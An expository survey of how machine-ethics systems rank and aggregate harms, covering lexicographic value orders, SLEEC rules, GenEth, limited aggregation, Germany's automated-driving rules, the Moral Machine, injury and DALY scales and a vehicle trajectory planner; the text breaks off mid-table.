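This is place notation in base n + 1, where the count of harms in each class is a digit, and the scheme fails when a count exceeds n. If the classes have different limits, the weight of each class is the product of (limit + 1) over all the classes below it. With at most ten annoyances and three bruises, weights of 1 for an annoyance, 11 for a bruise and 44 for a harm in the next class up are enough. Without limits, no fixed weights will work. ASP solvers avoid the problem by accepting priority levels directly.

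### Priority between the people affected

A ranking can also depend on who suffers the harm. A programmer might place patients above visitors, or people above the robot. A 2020 proposal for self-driving cars by Evans and colleagues makes this priority depend on the situation, for instance by giving more weight to the claims of whoever is in more danger.

Two programmers who agree on how to rank harms and people can still build robots that act differently, because each must also decide which ranking the robot applies first. Suppose one plan bruises a patient and another breaks a visitor's arm. A robot that compares severity first will choose the plan that bruises the patient, while one that compares people first, and ranks patients above visitors, will choose the other plan.

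### Comparing whole plans by prioritised values

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) applies lexicographic order to plans with several steps. Each of the agent's values is a formula that a plan either satisfies or does not. The formulas use linear temporal logic, which can express claims about a sequence of states. The operator G means "at every point from now on" and F means "at some point", so G ¬dangerous is the value "never do anything dangerous".

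A *moral conflict* arises when no plan satisfies all the values, so the agent must give some up. Minimizing the number of values given up does not always determine which to keep. For example, a robot that can keep only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" loses one value either way. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort the values into priority classes, and the agent consults a lower class only when the higher classes do not settle the choice.

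Two plans can be compared on a class of values in two ways. Under the qualitative order, one plan beats another if it satisfies every value that the other satisfies and at least one more. Under the quantitative order, the plan that satisfies more values wins. Suppose a class contains "keep quiet", "close doors" and "keep the corridor clear". If one plan satisfies only the first value and another satisfies only the other two, the plans are incomparable under the qualitative order, but the second wins under the quantitative order. The quantitative order can rank more pairs of plans, but it is only appropriate if all the values in a class matter equally.

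Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Far from the theatre, the two plans compare as follows:

| Value or goal | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | satisfied | satisfied |
| Never annoying | satisfied | broken |
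| Reach the destination | satisfied | satisfied |
| Reach it without delay | broken | satisfied |

"Never dangerous" is in the first class and "never annoying" in the second. The two delivery goals form their own class, whose rank depends on a setting called the degree of morality. At 3, the goals rank last, so the robot asks. At 2, which might suit an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the goals rank above "never annoying", so the robot sounds its horn. Near the theatre, sounding the horn would violate "never dangerous", so the robot asks even when the delivery is urgent. Grandi and colleagues advise against allowing a setting of 1, which would put the delivery above safety.

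A lexicographic order makes the choice easy to explain, since one value or set of values always decides between two plans. Comparing two plans takes little computation, but finding out whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, so adding values does not move the problem into a harder class.

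Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that the method has more trouble with values that an agent can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. Once the robot has sounded its horn, it has broken "never annoying", and sounding it nineteen more times does not change the comparison. A programmer who cares about the number of people harmed needs a separate formula for each person, or a different kind of ranking. The framework also assumes one agent, a known environment and actions whose results are certain. As of 2022, its designers had not tried it on a robot.

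### Who supplies the order

In the blood delivery example, the designers decided that danger matters more than annoyance, and few people would object. But designers also decide less obvious questions, such as whether an urgent delivery justifies sounding the horn, and patients and surgeons might answer those differently.

Law can also supply an order, though usually a coarse one. Programmers can treat legal rules as hard limits and use ethical preferences only to choose among the lawful plans. This is a lexicographic order in which avoiding illegality always comes first, even though it sometimes should not. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose passenger needs urgent medical attention. An unauthorised shortcut to the hospital may be justified, while the same shortcut on a leisure trip would not be, but a hard legal limit rules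 out both.

A third approach is to consult the people who know the setting. Townsend and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in 2022, which produces *SLEEC rules*, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they cover. Philosophers, lawyers and specialists in the domain begin with general principles and a list of what the robot can do. They draft a rule, look for conflicts, add exceptions and repeat. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, discuss a rule from this procedure for a nursing-home robot. In shortened form:

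```
IF the user asks for open curtains THEN open them,
  UNLESS the user is undressed IN WHICH CASE refuse and explain,
    UNLESS the user is highly distressed IN WHICH CASE open them.
```

Under the exceptions, privacy takes priority over the request, and relieving severe distress takes priority over privacy. This ranking doesn't require giving these concerns numbers or comparing them outside this situation.

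To turn such rules into logic, Troquard and colleagues read "unless" as "if not" rather than "if and only if not". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" then means that she attends if she is not in Rome, but leaves open whether she attends remotely if she is. They then attach each exception to the one before it. For example, the agent opens the curtains for a dressed user, refuses if the user is undressed, but opens them if the undressed user is in great distress. The resulting rules can run as a logic program in ASP.

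Because the exceptions are nested, their order matters. If we swap the last two lines, the program checks whether the user is undressed only when the user is highly distressed. The robot then opens the curtains on an undressed user who is calm, but refuses to open them when an undressed user is highly distressed. A reader could easily miss the mistake because the swapped rule contains the same conditions and responses.

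The people who were supposed to supply these rules found writing them difficult and slow in an experiment reported in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a tool for checking rules. The eight participants, who wrote in a special-purpose language, were two engineers, a doctor, a safety analyst, and one specialist each in ethics, law, philosophy and psychology. The first version of the tool did not check for mistakes such as an undefined event, so participants often had to guess what had gone wrong.

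*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) addresses a later stage of the same work. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a set of rules, finds a situation in which two rules conflict, and a language model then explains the conflict in ordinary English. The paper describes using the tool in two real-world case studies with non-technical stakeholders.

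*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) still uses this procedure. Experts and stakeholders revise the rules until they have dealt with every concern and conflict they identified. If they thought of every conflict, the robot has none to resolve while it is running. Grandi and colleagues' priority classes, by contrast, can settle a conflict that nobody foresaw, but only by applying a general order that may not suit the case.

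### Learning the order from cases

People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general ranking, so several programs learn the ranking from judged cases. An early one, W.D., gave each duty a weight, recommended the action with the largest weighted sum, and adjusted the weights when a user corrected it. Its successors used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples.

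Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the most general of these successors. GenEth scores each action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, for example from 1 to −1. It represents a case as the scores of the action that ethicists prefer minus the scores of the alternative. In the driving cases, a car's automatic control must decide whether to take over from the driver. The first two cases involve three duties:

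| Case | Ethicists prefer | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves to a clear lane to avoid an object | not taking over | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Driver drifts in and out of lane, nothing ahead | taking over | 0 | 2 | −2 |

GenEth also stores each case with the signs reversed, as an example of a preference that it must reject. Learning then proceeds as follows:

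1. The program sets a lower bound of −2 on every difference. Every case passes, including the reversed ones.
2. It raises the bounds until the reversed cases fail. After the first case, one bound is enough: autonomy at least −1.
3. If a correct case now fails too, the program adds an alternative set of bounds to cover it. After the second case, an action is preferable if lane and autonomy are both at least −1, or if lane is at least 1.

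When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then correct a verdict, name another feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. The fourth driving case, in which the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, required extending the scale for harm to people to run from −2 to 2.

The principle learned from six cases has five alternative conditions, and an action is preferable if it meets any one of them. Better lane-keeping is enough, as is better prevention of harm to people. Suppose a car will hit a pedestrian if it stays in its lane but can avoid her by swerving. Under the principle, each action is preferable to the other, since staying is better for lane-keeping and swerving is better for the pedestrian. This happens because none of the six cases set these two duties against each other.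 Anderson and Anderson say that the principle does not cover everything one might expect of a driving system, and that more cases would probably refine it.

They chose logical rules over weights because, they report, they had earlier proved that linear weights cannot capture the relations between duties. But linear weights can reproduce the verdicts in all six driving cases: 1 for preventing collisions, 2 for staying in lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 3 for preventing harm to people. If the options differ by 2 on each of the two conflicting duties, these weights also make the car swerve to avoid the pedestrian, since lane-keeping counts 4 against swerving and preventing harm counts 6 in favour. Matching the six verdicts does not show that a ranking is right, because lowering the weight on harm to 1.5 preserves all six but makes the car stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian.

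To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists. The questions covered reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider a refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

The figure somewhat overstates the program's performance. About 60% of the questions came from the cases that GenEth had learned from, so agreement on them mainly shows that other ethicists accept the training verdicts. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and agreed every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to press a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

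Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, doubt that anyone can really measure duties on a scale from −2 to 2. Their system learns from facts about a case instead. It judges replies by customer service staff, such as an employee who promotes a product as environmentally friendly when that has nothing to do with the customer's question. From three unethical replies and two acceptable ones, the system learned this rule, here in clingo's notation:

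```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), sensitive_slogan(V), not relevant(V).
```

The learning algorithm, XHAIL, first lists the conclusions it has to explain, in this case that three replies are unethical. It then collects every permitted fact that is true of each reply, and drops as many conditions as it can while still classifying the examples correctly. Learning this rule took 1.7 seconds. With two more scenarios, about disclosing a client's information and disparaging a competitor, the system learned three rules in 9.4 seconds.

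Dyoub and colleagues did not test the rules on new cases, and the examples don't establish that the first rule needs both of its conditions. All three unethical replies used a sensitive slogan and were irrelevant, while the two acceptable replies were relevant and used no such slogan, so either condition alone would separate them. The rules also label replies as unethical without ranking the violations, so an agent that had to choose between two unethical replies would need another way to rank them.

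### Rules drafted by language models

Language models can also reduce the work of writing rules. Usually, the model translates ordinary language into a formal program, and a solver runs it. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, reviews research on this approach and cites a 2026 result in which adding a Prolog solver improved language models' reasoning about statutes. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim but uses ASP.

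Other systems keep a person in charge of the decision. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) presents ProEthica, which advises professionals and does not choose actions for a robot. It retrieves precedents from engineering ethics and constrains a language model's analysis of a new case. Preliminary evaluations on published engineering cases indicate that it can find relevant precedents and produce structured analyses.

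Zhong and colleagues' prototype, Principles2Plan, comes closer to ranking harms for an agent. The user supplies a planning problem and some general principles, such as privacy or beneficence. A language model drafts specific rules and explains each one. The user corrects them and rates the significance of each good or bad feature from 1 to 5. The model then writes code in a planning language that can express ethical rules, an approach related to the one in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021). After the user checks the code, another program converts the rules into costs on actions, and a standard planner looks for a plan. The user sees this plan next to the one the planner produces without the rules.

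The tests covered rule drafting and code generation, using nine scenarios in three domains, according to *Machine Ethics*, a project page that summarises the research. The drafted rules averaged 0.82 on Sentence-BERT similarity, which measures how close texts are in meaning. Code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases with minimal manual edits. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional.

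Similar wording is a weak test of whether two rankings agree. "Annoy a visitor rather than delay a patient" and "delay a patient rather than annoy a visitor" use the same words but rank the two harms in opposite order. Code that runs correctly can also produce a plan that the people affected would reject.

The five levels of significance raise the same problem as the fracture and the bruises. Zhong and colleagues do not state the cost assigned to each level. If the costs were simply 1 to 5, six features at level 1 would outweigh one at level 5, even if the user who chose those levels did not mean them to be added.

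## Comparing harms that differ in kind, number and victim

Anyone who ranks harms by weights or a lexicographic order assumes that, of any two harms, either one is worse or they are equally bad. This may be false for some pairs.

### Harms of different kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. This test is known as the small-improvement argument.

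The test also works for harms. Suppose a hospital robot has two plans. Plan A leaves a patient in pain for ten minutes, and plan B lets a visitor overhear another patient's diagnosis. The nurses find neither plan worse. If the plans were equally bad, shortening the pain to nine minutes would make plan A the less harmful one. If the nurses still find neither plan worse after that change, the plans are incommensurable.

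Reluctance to choose between two options does not by itself show that they can't be compared. James Griffin pointed out that we can miss what we gave up even when the comparison was easy. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may take two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate.

Some philosophers deny that the small-improvement argument succeeds. One plan may be worse even though nobody has enough information to tell which. Or the word "worse" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that in borderline cases there is no definite answer about which plan is worse.

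Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the argument but denies that the options are therefore incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, called being *on a par*. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, are on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that one small step in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

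These explanations lead to different advice for the robot's programmer. If the nurses lack information, more facts about the patient and the visitor may settle which plan to choose. Chang thinks either choice is justified if the plans are on a par, but neither is if they are incomparable.

A program that gives each plan one score cannot represent parity or incomparability, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, shows that a common alternative, Pareto optimisation, does not solve the problem. It keeps every option unless another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If an agent has the two objectives of preventing genocide and eating cake, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake both pass this filter, even though the choice between them is easy.

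Wang suggests giving the agent several scoring functions with slightly different weights, each of them defensible, and letting it prefer an option only if all of them agree. For the hospital robot, let a minute of pain count 1, and let the breach of privacy count 8 in one function and 12 in the other:

| Pain under plan A | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Less harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
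| 10 minutes | 10 | 8 or 12 | functions disagree |
| 9 minutes | 9 | 8 or 12 | functions disagree |
| 7 minutes | 7 | 8 or 12 | A |

The disagreement remains after a small improvement to one plan, as it should if the plans are incommensurable. With a single weight of 10 for the breach, the plans would tie at ten minutes, and one minute less pain would break the tie. Wang offers the method as a concept and does not test it. Someone also has to choose the range of weights. If the range is very wide, the agent will be able to rank almost nothing, and if it is very narrow, the agent will treat almost no choice as hard.

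### Lives and property in the drone dilemma

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, met the same problem when they built a formal agent that judges decisions as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. Their main test case is a military drone with orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone reaches the launcher, a missile heads toward a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can either put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed, or destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

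To judge a decision by its consequences, the agent compares its good results with the good results of the alternative, and its bad results with the bad ones. A decision is acceptable only if its results are preferable in both comparisons. Here the results belong to different *fields*. The civilians' safety is in the field of humans, while the drone, the mission and the factory are in the field of goods. If the designer does not rank the fields, the agent judges both decisions undetermined. If the designer ranks humans above goods, shielding the civilians is acceptable and continuing the mission is unacceptable.

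Ranking the fields produces a lexicographic order with two classes. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the size of the harms, so a scratch to one civilian would outweigh the loss of the whole factory. The model also covers only the immediate outcome, so if the factory's ammunition protects other people, their safety is left out of the comparison.

The same agent can apply the doctrine of double effect, which requires it to determine whether a harm is proportionate to a benefit. For this test, the designers assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, although they rank humans above goods in the other test. Shielding the civilians fails the doctrine because the drone's destruction is the means of saving them. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

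A ranking of single facts also does not determine how to compare sets of facts. In their version of the case where the agent can push a man off a bridge to save five others, the good result of pushing is that five people live. The good results of not pushing are that the man lives and that the agent is not a murderer. Suppose the designer prefers five people alive to one, but prefers not being a murderer to both. Bonnemains and colleagues consider two criteria:

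- A set is preferable if each of its facts is better than some fact in the other set. The result of pushing is then preferable, because five lives are better than one.
- A set is preferable if, for each fact in the other set, it contains a better one. The results of not pushing are then preferable, because not being a murderer is better than the only fact on the other side.

### Choosing with a partial order

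An order that leaves some pairs unranked is a *partial order*. An agent can still use one by discarding every option that is worse than another available option. Amartya Sen calls this *maximisation* and contrasts it with *optimisation*, which requires an option at least as good as every other. If the hospital robot has a plan C that leaves the same patient in pain for twelve minutes, it discards C because plan A is better. It keeps both A and B because neither is better than the other. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues for this weaker standard on the practical ground that an agent may have to choose before the judging is complete.

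The agent can then choose among the remaining options at random or by some lesser consideration, such as speed. That seems harmless when little is at stake, but Wang notes that tossing a coin often seems inappropriate when the choice is serious.

The agent can also ask a person. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and create new dangers, but there is time to ask when a decision is less urgent. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers between US regions. They compared total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They used the simulation to rule out policies that were worse than another on these measures, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

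Finally, the agent can refuse to choose. If the drone does nothing, however, the missile harms the civilians and the launcher still threatens the factory. This is worse than destroying the launcher, so a partial order that includes inaction as an option would already have ruled inaction out.

Arbitrary picks can add up to a bad result when choices repeat. Suppose plan A involves nine minutes of pain and plan B is the breach of privacy. The two are incommensurable, and the robot arbitrarily picks plan B. Before it acts, plan A is replaced by a plan with eleven minutes of pain. With the weights used above, this new plan and plan B are also incommensurable, so the robot may switch. It then ends up with eleven minutes of pain when it could have chosen nine, although each step was permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Broome's answer to a similar puzzle about careers.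 He argues that someone who chose law over music has also chosen it over any worse career in music, and should stick to law unless they repudiate the earlier choice. A programmer can imitate this by storing the rejected options and ruling out anything worse than one of them.

### Whether to count people

Ranking harms by kind does not determine how many people have to suffer one harm before it outweighs another. The weighted sums in the previous section rely on the assumption that bruising two people is twice as bad as bruising one. John Taurek rejected that assumption in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his main example, one person needs a whole dose of a drug to survive and five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives all six people an equal chance of survival. On average, three of them would die, compared with one if the five always got the drug.

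One of Taurek's reasons is that nobody suffers the combined loss of several people. Each of the five stands to lose only their own life.

Taurek also argues from what people may do for themselves, an argument that Parfit (1978) restates in *Innumerate Ethics* in order to answer it. Most of us believe that if we could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything ourselves, we ought to save the life. Yet the arm's owner, if he had to choose, would be allowed to save his arm instead. Taurek infers that we may take the owner's side and save the arm too. If so, we have no general duty to prevent the greater loss, and so no such duty to save five people rather than one.

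Parfit answers that the owner has this permission because he would lose his own arm. We would lose nothing, so we don't have the same permission. He also argues that larger numbers matter because each person counts equally, so each additional person adds the same weight.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon defend saving the greater number without adding together different people's claims. If we can save either Ann or Bob, we should toss a coin. Suppose Carol is in danger next to Bob, so that we can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol. If we still toss a coin, we act as we would if Carol weren't there, which treats her life as if it had no weight. Her claim should therefore break the tie. Henning (2023) describes critics who reject any appeal to the combined weight of several people's good. Some of these critics also deny that we ought to save the greater number.

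Kamm limits what may break a tie. If Carol only has a sore throat, Kamm would still toss the coin, because Ann should not lose her equal chance of survival to a sore throat. Under a lexicographic rule, one death on each side is a tie, so the lesser harms decide and Ann dies because of the sore throat.

### Limited aggregation

Many people want to add up some harms but not others. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) begins with two common judgements. The first is that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The second is that we ought to save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. A weighted sum contradicts the second judgement, and a lexicographic order with death in the highest class contradicts the first.

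Scanlon's best-known example of the second judgement is Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match for its many viewers. Hart would save Jones however many people are watching, and includes this among the cases a good theory of *limited aggregation* should get right.

Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation is called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out clause by clause. In outline:

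1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The agent should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

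Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is relevant by asking whether the person who has it could permissibly put himself first. A person is not permitted to cure his own headache instead of saving a stranger's life, so headaches are irrelevant when a life is at stake. Taurek's example suggests that a person is permitted to save his own arm instead of the stranger's life, so the loss of an arm is relevant.

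Suppose that a rescue robot can do only one of three things: save one person's life, prevent 21 broken arms or prevent 421 headaches. Let a death count 400, a broken arm 20 and a headache 1, and let a claim be relevant if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Arms are then relevant to a death, and headaches to arms, but headaches are not relevant to a death. Readers who consider a broken arm too slight to compete with a life can put a more serious injury in its place. If the robot compares the options two at a time, it gets these results:

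| Comparison | Weighted sum | Lexicographic order | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life or 21 arms | arms (420 to 400) | life | arms |
| 21 arms or 421 headaches | headaches (421 to 420) | arms | headaches |
| One life or 421 headaches | headaches (421 to 400) | life | life |

The first two methods each produce a consistent ranking, although many people would dislike both. Limited aggregation produces a cycle: the arms outrank the life, the headaches outrank the arms, and the life outranks the headaches. Whichever option the robot chooses, another would prevent more harm, so a least-harm rule that compares options in pairs cannot select any of them.

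Voorhoeve avoids the cycle by applying clause 4 to all the available options together. As long as the robot can save a life, the headaches are irrelevant, even when compared with the arms. The arms then have the highest total, 420 to 400.

This makes the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available. If someone else rescues the dying person before the robot chooses, the headaches become relevant, and the robot switches from the arms to the headaches. The switch looks inconsistent, because the robot was not going to save that person anyway, and it violates a standard formal test of consistent choice. Voorhoeve replies that curing headaches while someone is dying is a different option from curing them when no life is in danger.

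Because the right choice depends on which other options are available, a program that follows Voorhoeve's rule has to decide which claims are relevant before it deletes any options. Programmers may naturally try to speed up the program by first deleting every option that another option beats. Here the arms beat the life, so the program would delete the life, compare only the arms and the headaches, and wrongly pick the headaches.

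Joe Horton has raised another problem, about groups with mixed claims. Voorhoeve's rule needs some interpretation for such groups, so here a claim counts if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. In the east wing of a building, the robot can either prevent 21 broken arms or save one life, and it prevents the broken arms. In the west wing, it can prevent either 50 headaches or two broken arms, and it prevents the headaches because two broken arms count as much as only 40 headaches.

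Now suppose that a single switch controls both wings. One setting prevents the 21 broken arms and the 50 headaches. The other saves the life and prevents the two broken arms. The headaches no longer count because they are now weighed against a life, so the robot chooses the life and the two arms, by 440 to 420. It chose neither when it decided each wing separately. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that limited aggregation cannot avoid such reversals but denies that they are devastating. A programmer still has to decide whether the robot treats the two wings as one choice or two.

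### Weights for groups of people

Everything above treats equal injuries to different people as equally bad. Bonnemains and colleagues explicitly assume that all human lives are equal, and say they do so to avoid further ethical problems. A programmer could easily drop this assumption and multiply each harm by a weight for the victim's group.

Suppose a car cannot stop in time and must hit either one 40-year-old or two people over 70, with the same injury to each person hit. If the car minimizes total weighted harm and everyone has a weight of 1, it hits the 40-year-old. If people over 70 have a weight of 0.6, their total is 1.2, and the car still hits the 40-year-old. If their weight is 0.4, their total is 0.8, and the car hits them instead. Two programmers who both wanted to give older people "somewhat less" weight could easily choose values on opposite sides of 0.5, and their cars would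 then hit different people.

Germany has ruled out such weights. In 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport ministry had set up, published twenty rules. Several bear directly on least-harm rules:

- Cars must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
- Programmers cannot settle in advance, in a way that is ethically beyond question, whether a car should take one human life or another.
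- If an accident is unavoidable, cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Programmers may not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act made two of these principles law for autonomous vehicles: human life has the highest priority, and systems may not weight lives by personal characteristics.

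The rule about numbers seems to forbid and permit the same thing. The commission explains that a general policy of reducing injuries can be acceptable if it lowers the risk for every road user equally. Before an accident, nobody knows whether they will be among the few or the many, so everyone can have reason to accept the policy. The car still may not sacrifice a bystander to save a group, because another part of the same rule says that the people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

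Even without group weights, personal features still affect the calculation if the car uses them to predict injuries. An older pedestrian is more likely to die from a given impact than a younger one, so a program that counts all deaths equally but uses age to predict them will tend to steer towards the younger person. Similarly, if a car can hit either a cyclist with a helmet or one without, minimising the predicted injury means hitting the one who took precautions. The German rule appears to exclude using age in this way, since it bans any distinction by age or physical constitution. It does not mention helmets, which are not features of a person's body.

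### What the Moral Machine measured

Some researchers have asked the public how to rank victims. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when an accident was unavoidable. As *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026) summarises the design, each participant saw thirteen scenarios with two possible outcomes. The scenarios varied nine factors:

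- people or pets
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- law-abiding people or jaywalkers
- fit people or less fit ones
- high or low social status
- staying on course or swerving

Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Because the features varied at random, they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that participants would spare a character. Participants most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's.

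Countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes many Asian countries. The Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for people over pets and a stronger preference for women and for fit people. Participants in countries with more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number.

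In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues showed how an agent could act on such data. They used answers from about 1.3 million Moral Machine participants to learn a model of each person's preferences. Given a new dilemma, their program predicts how these people would vote and combines the predicted votes into a decision.

There are several reasons not to use the data as a guide:

- The participants were not a representative sample. They chose to visit the website, and most were men in their twenties or thirties with a college education.
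- The scenarios supplied the categories. Bonnemains and colleagues object that the website describes people as young or old, athletic or obese, and so leads visitors to base their choices on a biased classification. Bigman and Gray tested a related worry in a 2020 study that added the option of treating both sides equally. Most participants then chose to ignore features such as age, sex and status.
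- A common preference may still be unjust. The preference for the young conflicts directly with the German rules, and the preference for people of high status would be hard to defend anywhere.

The scenarios also leave out most of what a car's software decides. A real car cannot reliably detect social status, and it can rarely predict with certainty that someone will die. Wang points to an argument that the real ethical questions in automated driving concern how a car distributes risk in ordinary traffic, such as how much room it leaves a cyclist.

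### Scales for injuries and ill health

To compare different harms, a planner needs some measure of how bad an injury is. Doctors and health economists have built several, but for other purposes.

The Abbreviated Injury Scale, which dates from around 1970, grades single injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). Crash investigators and trauma doctors use it to compare injuries. The grades mainly reflect the threat to life, and they put injuries in order without measuring how much worse one is than another. The loss of a finger gets a low grade because it rarely kills, even if it ends the career of someone like Raz's clarinettist.

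Susan Baker and colleagues introduced the Injury Severity Score in 1974 to predict whether patients with more than one injury would survive. It takes the highest grade in each of the three worst-injured body regions, squares the three grades and adds them. A patient with grades 5, 0 and 0 scores 25, and so does a patient with grades 4, 3 and 0. Baker and colleagues squared the grades because the result fitted death rates better than a plain sum. A good fit to death rates in hospital patients does not establish that the two patients suffered equal harm, and it is even weaker evidence of how to weigh one person's injuries against another's.

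Health economists need weights because they compare treatments for different diseases. One common unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which Voorhoeve (2018) defines as an amount of health-related well-being as valuable to a person as one year in full health. Curing a condition that would have reduced someone's health by a tenth for ten years gains one QALY.

Studies of the global burden of disease measure losses in a similar unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). It adds the years of life lost through early death to the years lived in poor health, after multiplying the years in poor health by a *disability weight* between 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death. For the 2010 study, Salomon and colleagues derived the weights from surveys of about 30,000 people. In most questions, respondents read descriptions of two people with different health problems and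 said which was healthier.

The weights measure severity at one moment, so duration can reverse a ranking. In the 2013 revision of the study, a migraine attack has a weight of 0.441 and a recently broken forearm 0.028, so a robot that compared only the weights would break one person's forearm to prevent another's migraine. But if the migraine lasts a day and the fracture takes six weeks to heal, the person with the migraine loses 0.44 days of healthy life and the person with the fracture loses 1.18.

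Both units also weight people differently by group, which the German rules exclude. If a younger person would lose 60 years of healthy life by dying and an older person would lose 10, a program that minimises lost life years gives the younger person six times the weight. QALYs count a year with a disability for less than a year in full health, so saving a disabled person's life gains fewer QALYs. Many critics consider this discriminatory even in health policy, where the purpose is to divide a budget rather than to choose whom to hit.

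Disability weights can also set a threshold for limited aggregation. One proposal for public health insurance in the Netherlands would have excluded conditions that cause less than 0.1 DALYs per patient a year. The insurance would not have covered treatment for a fungal infection that disfigures toenails, however many people had it.

### Harm estimates in a vehicle's planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, built estimates of harm into software that chooses a car's path. The planner repeats the following steps as the car drives:

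1. It generates many possible paths for the next few seconds.
2. It predicts where other road users will be and calculates the probability that each path leads to a collision with each of them.
3. It estimates the harm of each possible collision as a number between 0 and 1, from physical quantities such as mass, speed and the angle of impact. The formula comes from a statistical model fitted to accident records.
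4. It multiplies the probability by the harm, which gives a risk for each person.
5. It combines the risks according to several principles, including a low total, special concern for the person at greatest risk, and equal treatment. It adds these to ordinary costs such as lost time, and selects the path with the lowest result.

The estimate treats a pedestrian differently from someone inside a car, because a car protects its occupants, but it does not use age or sex. The designers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. It works with a weighted sum, so its behaviour depends on the weights for the principles. A simplified example uses only the total risk and the highest risk:

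| | Risk to occupant | Risk to cyclist | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Path 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

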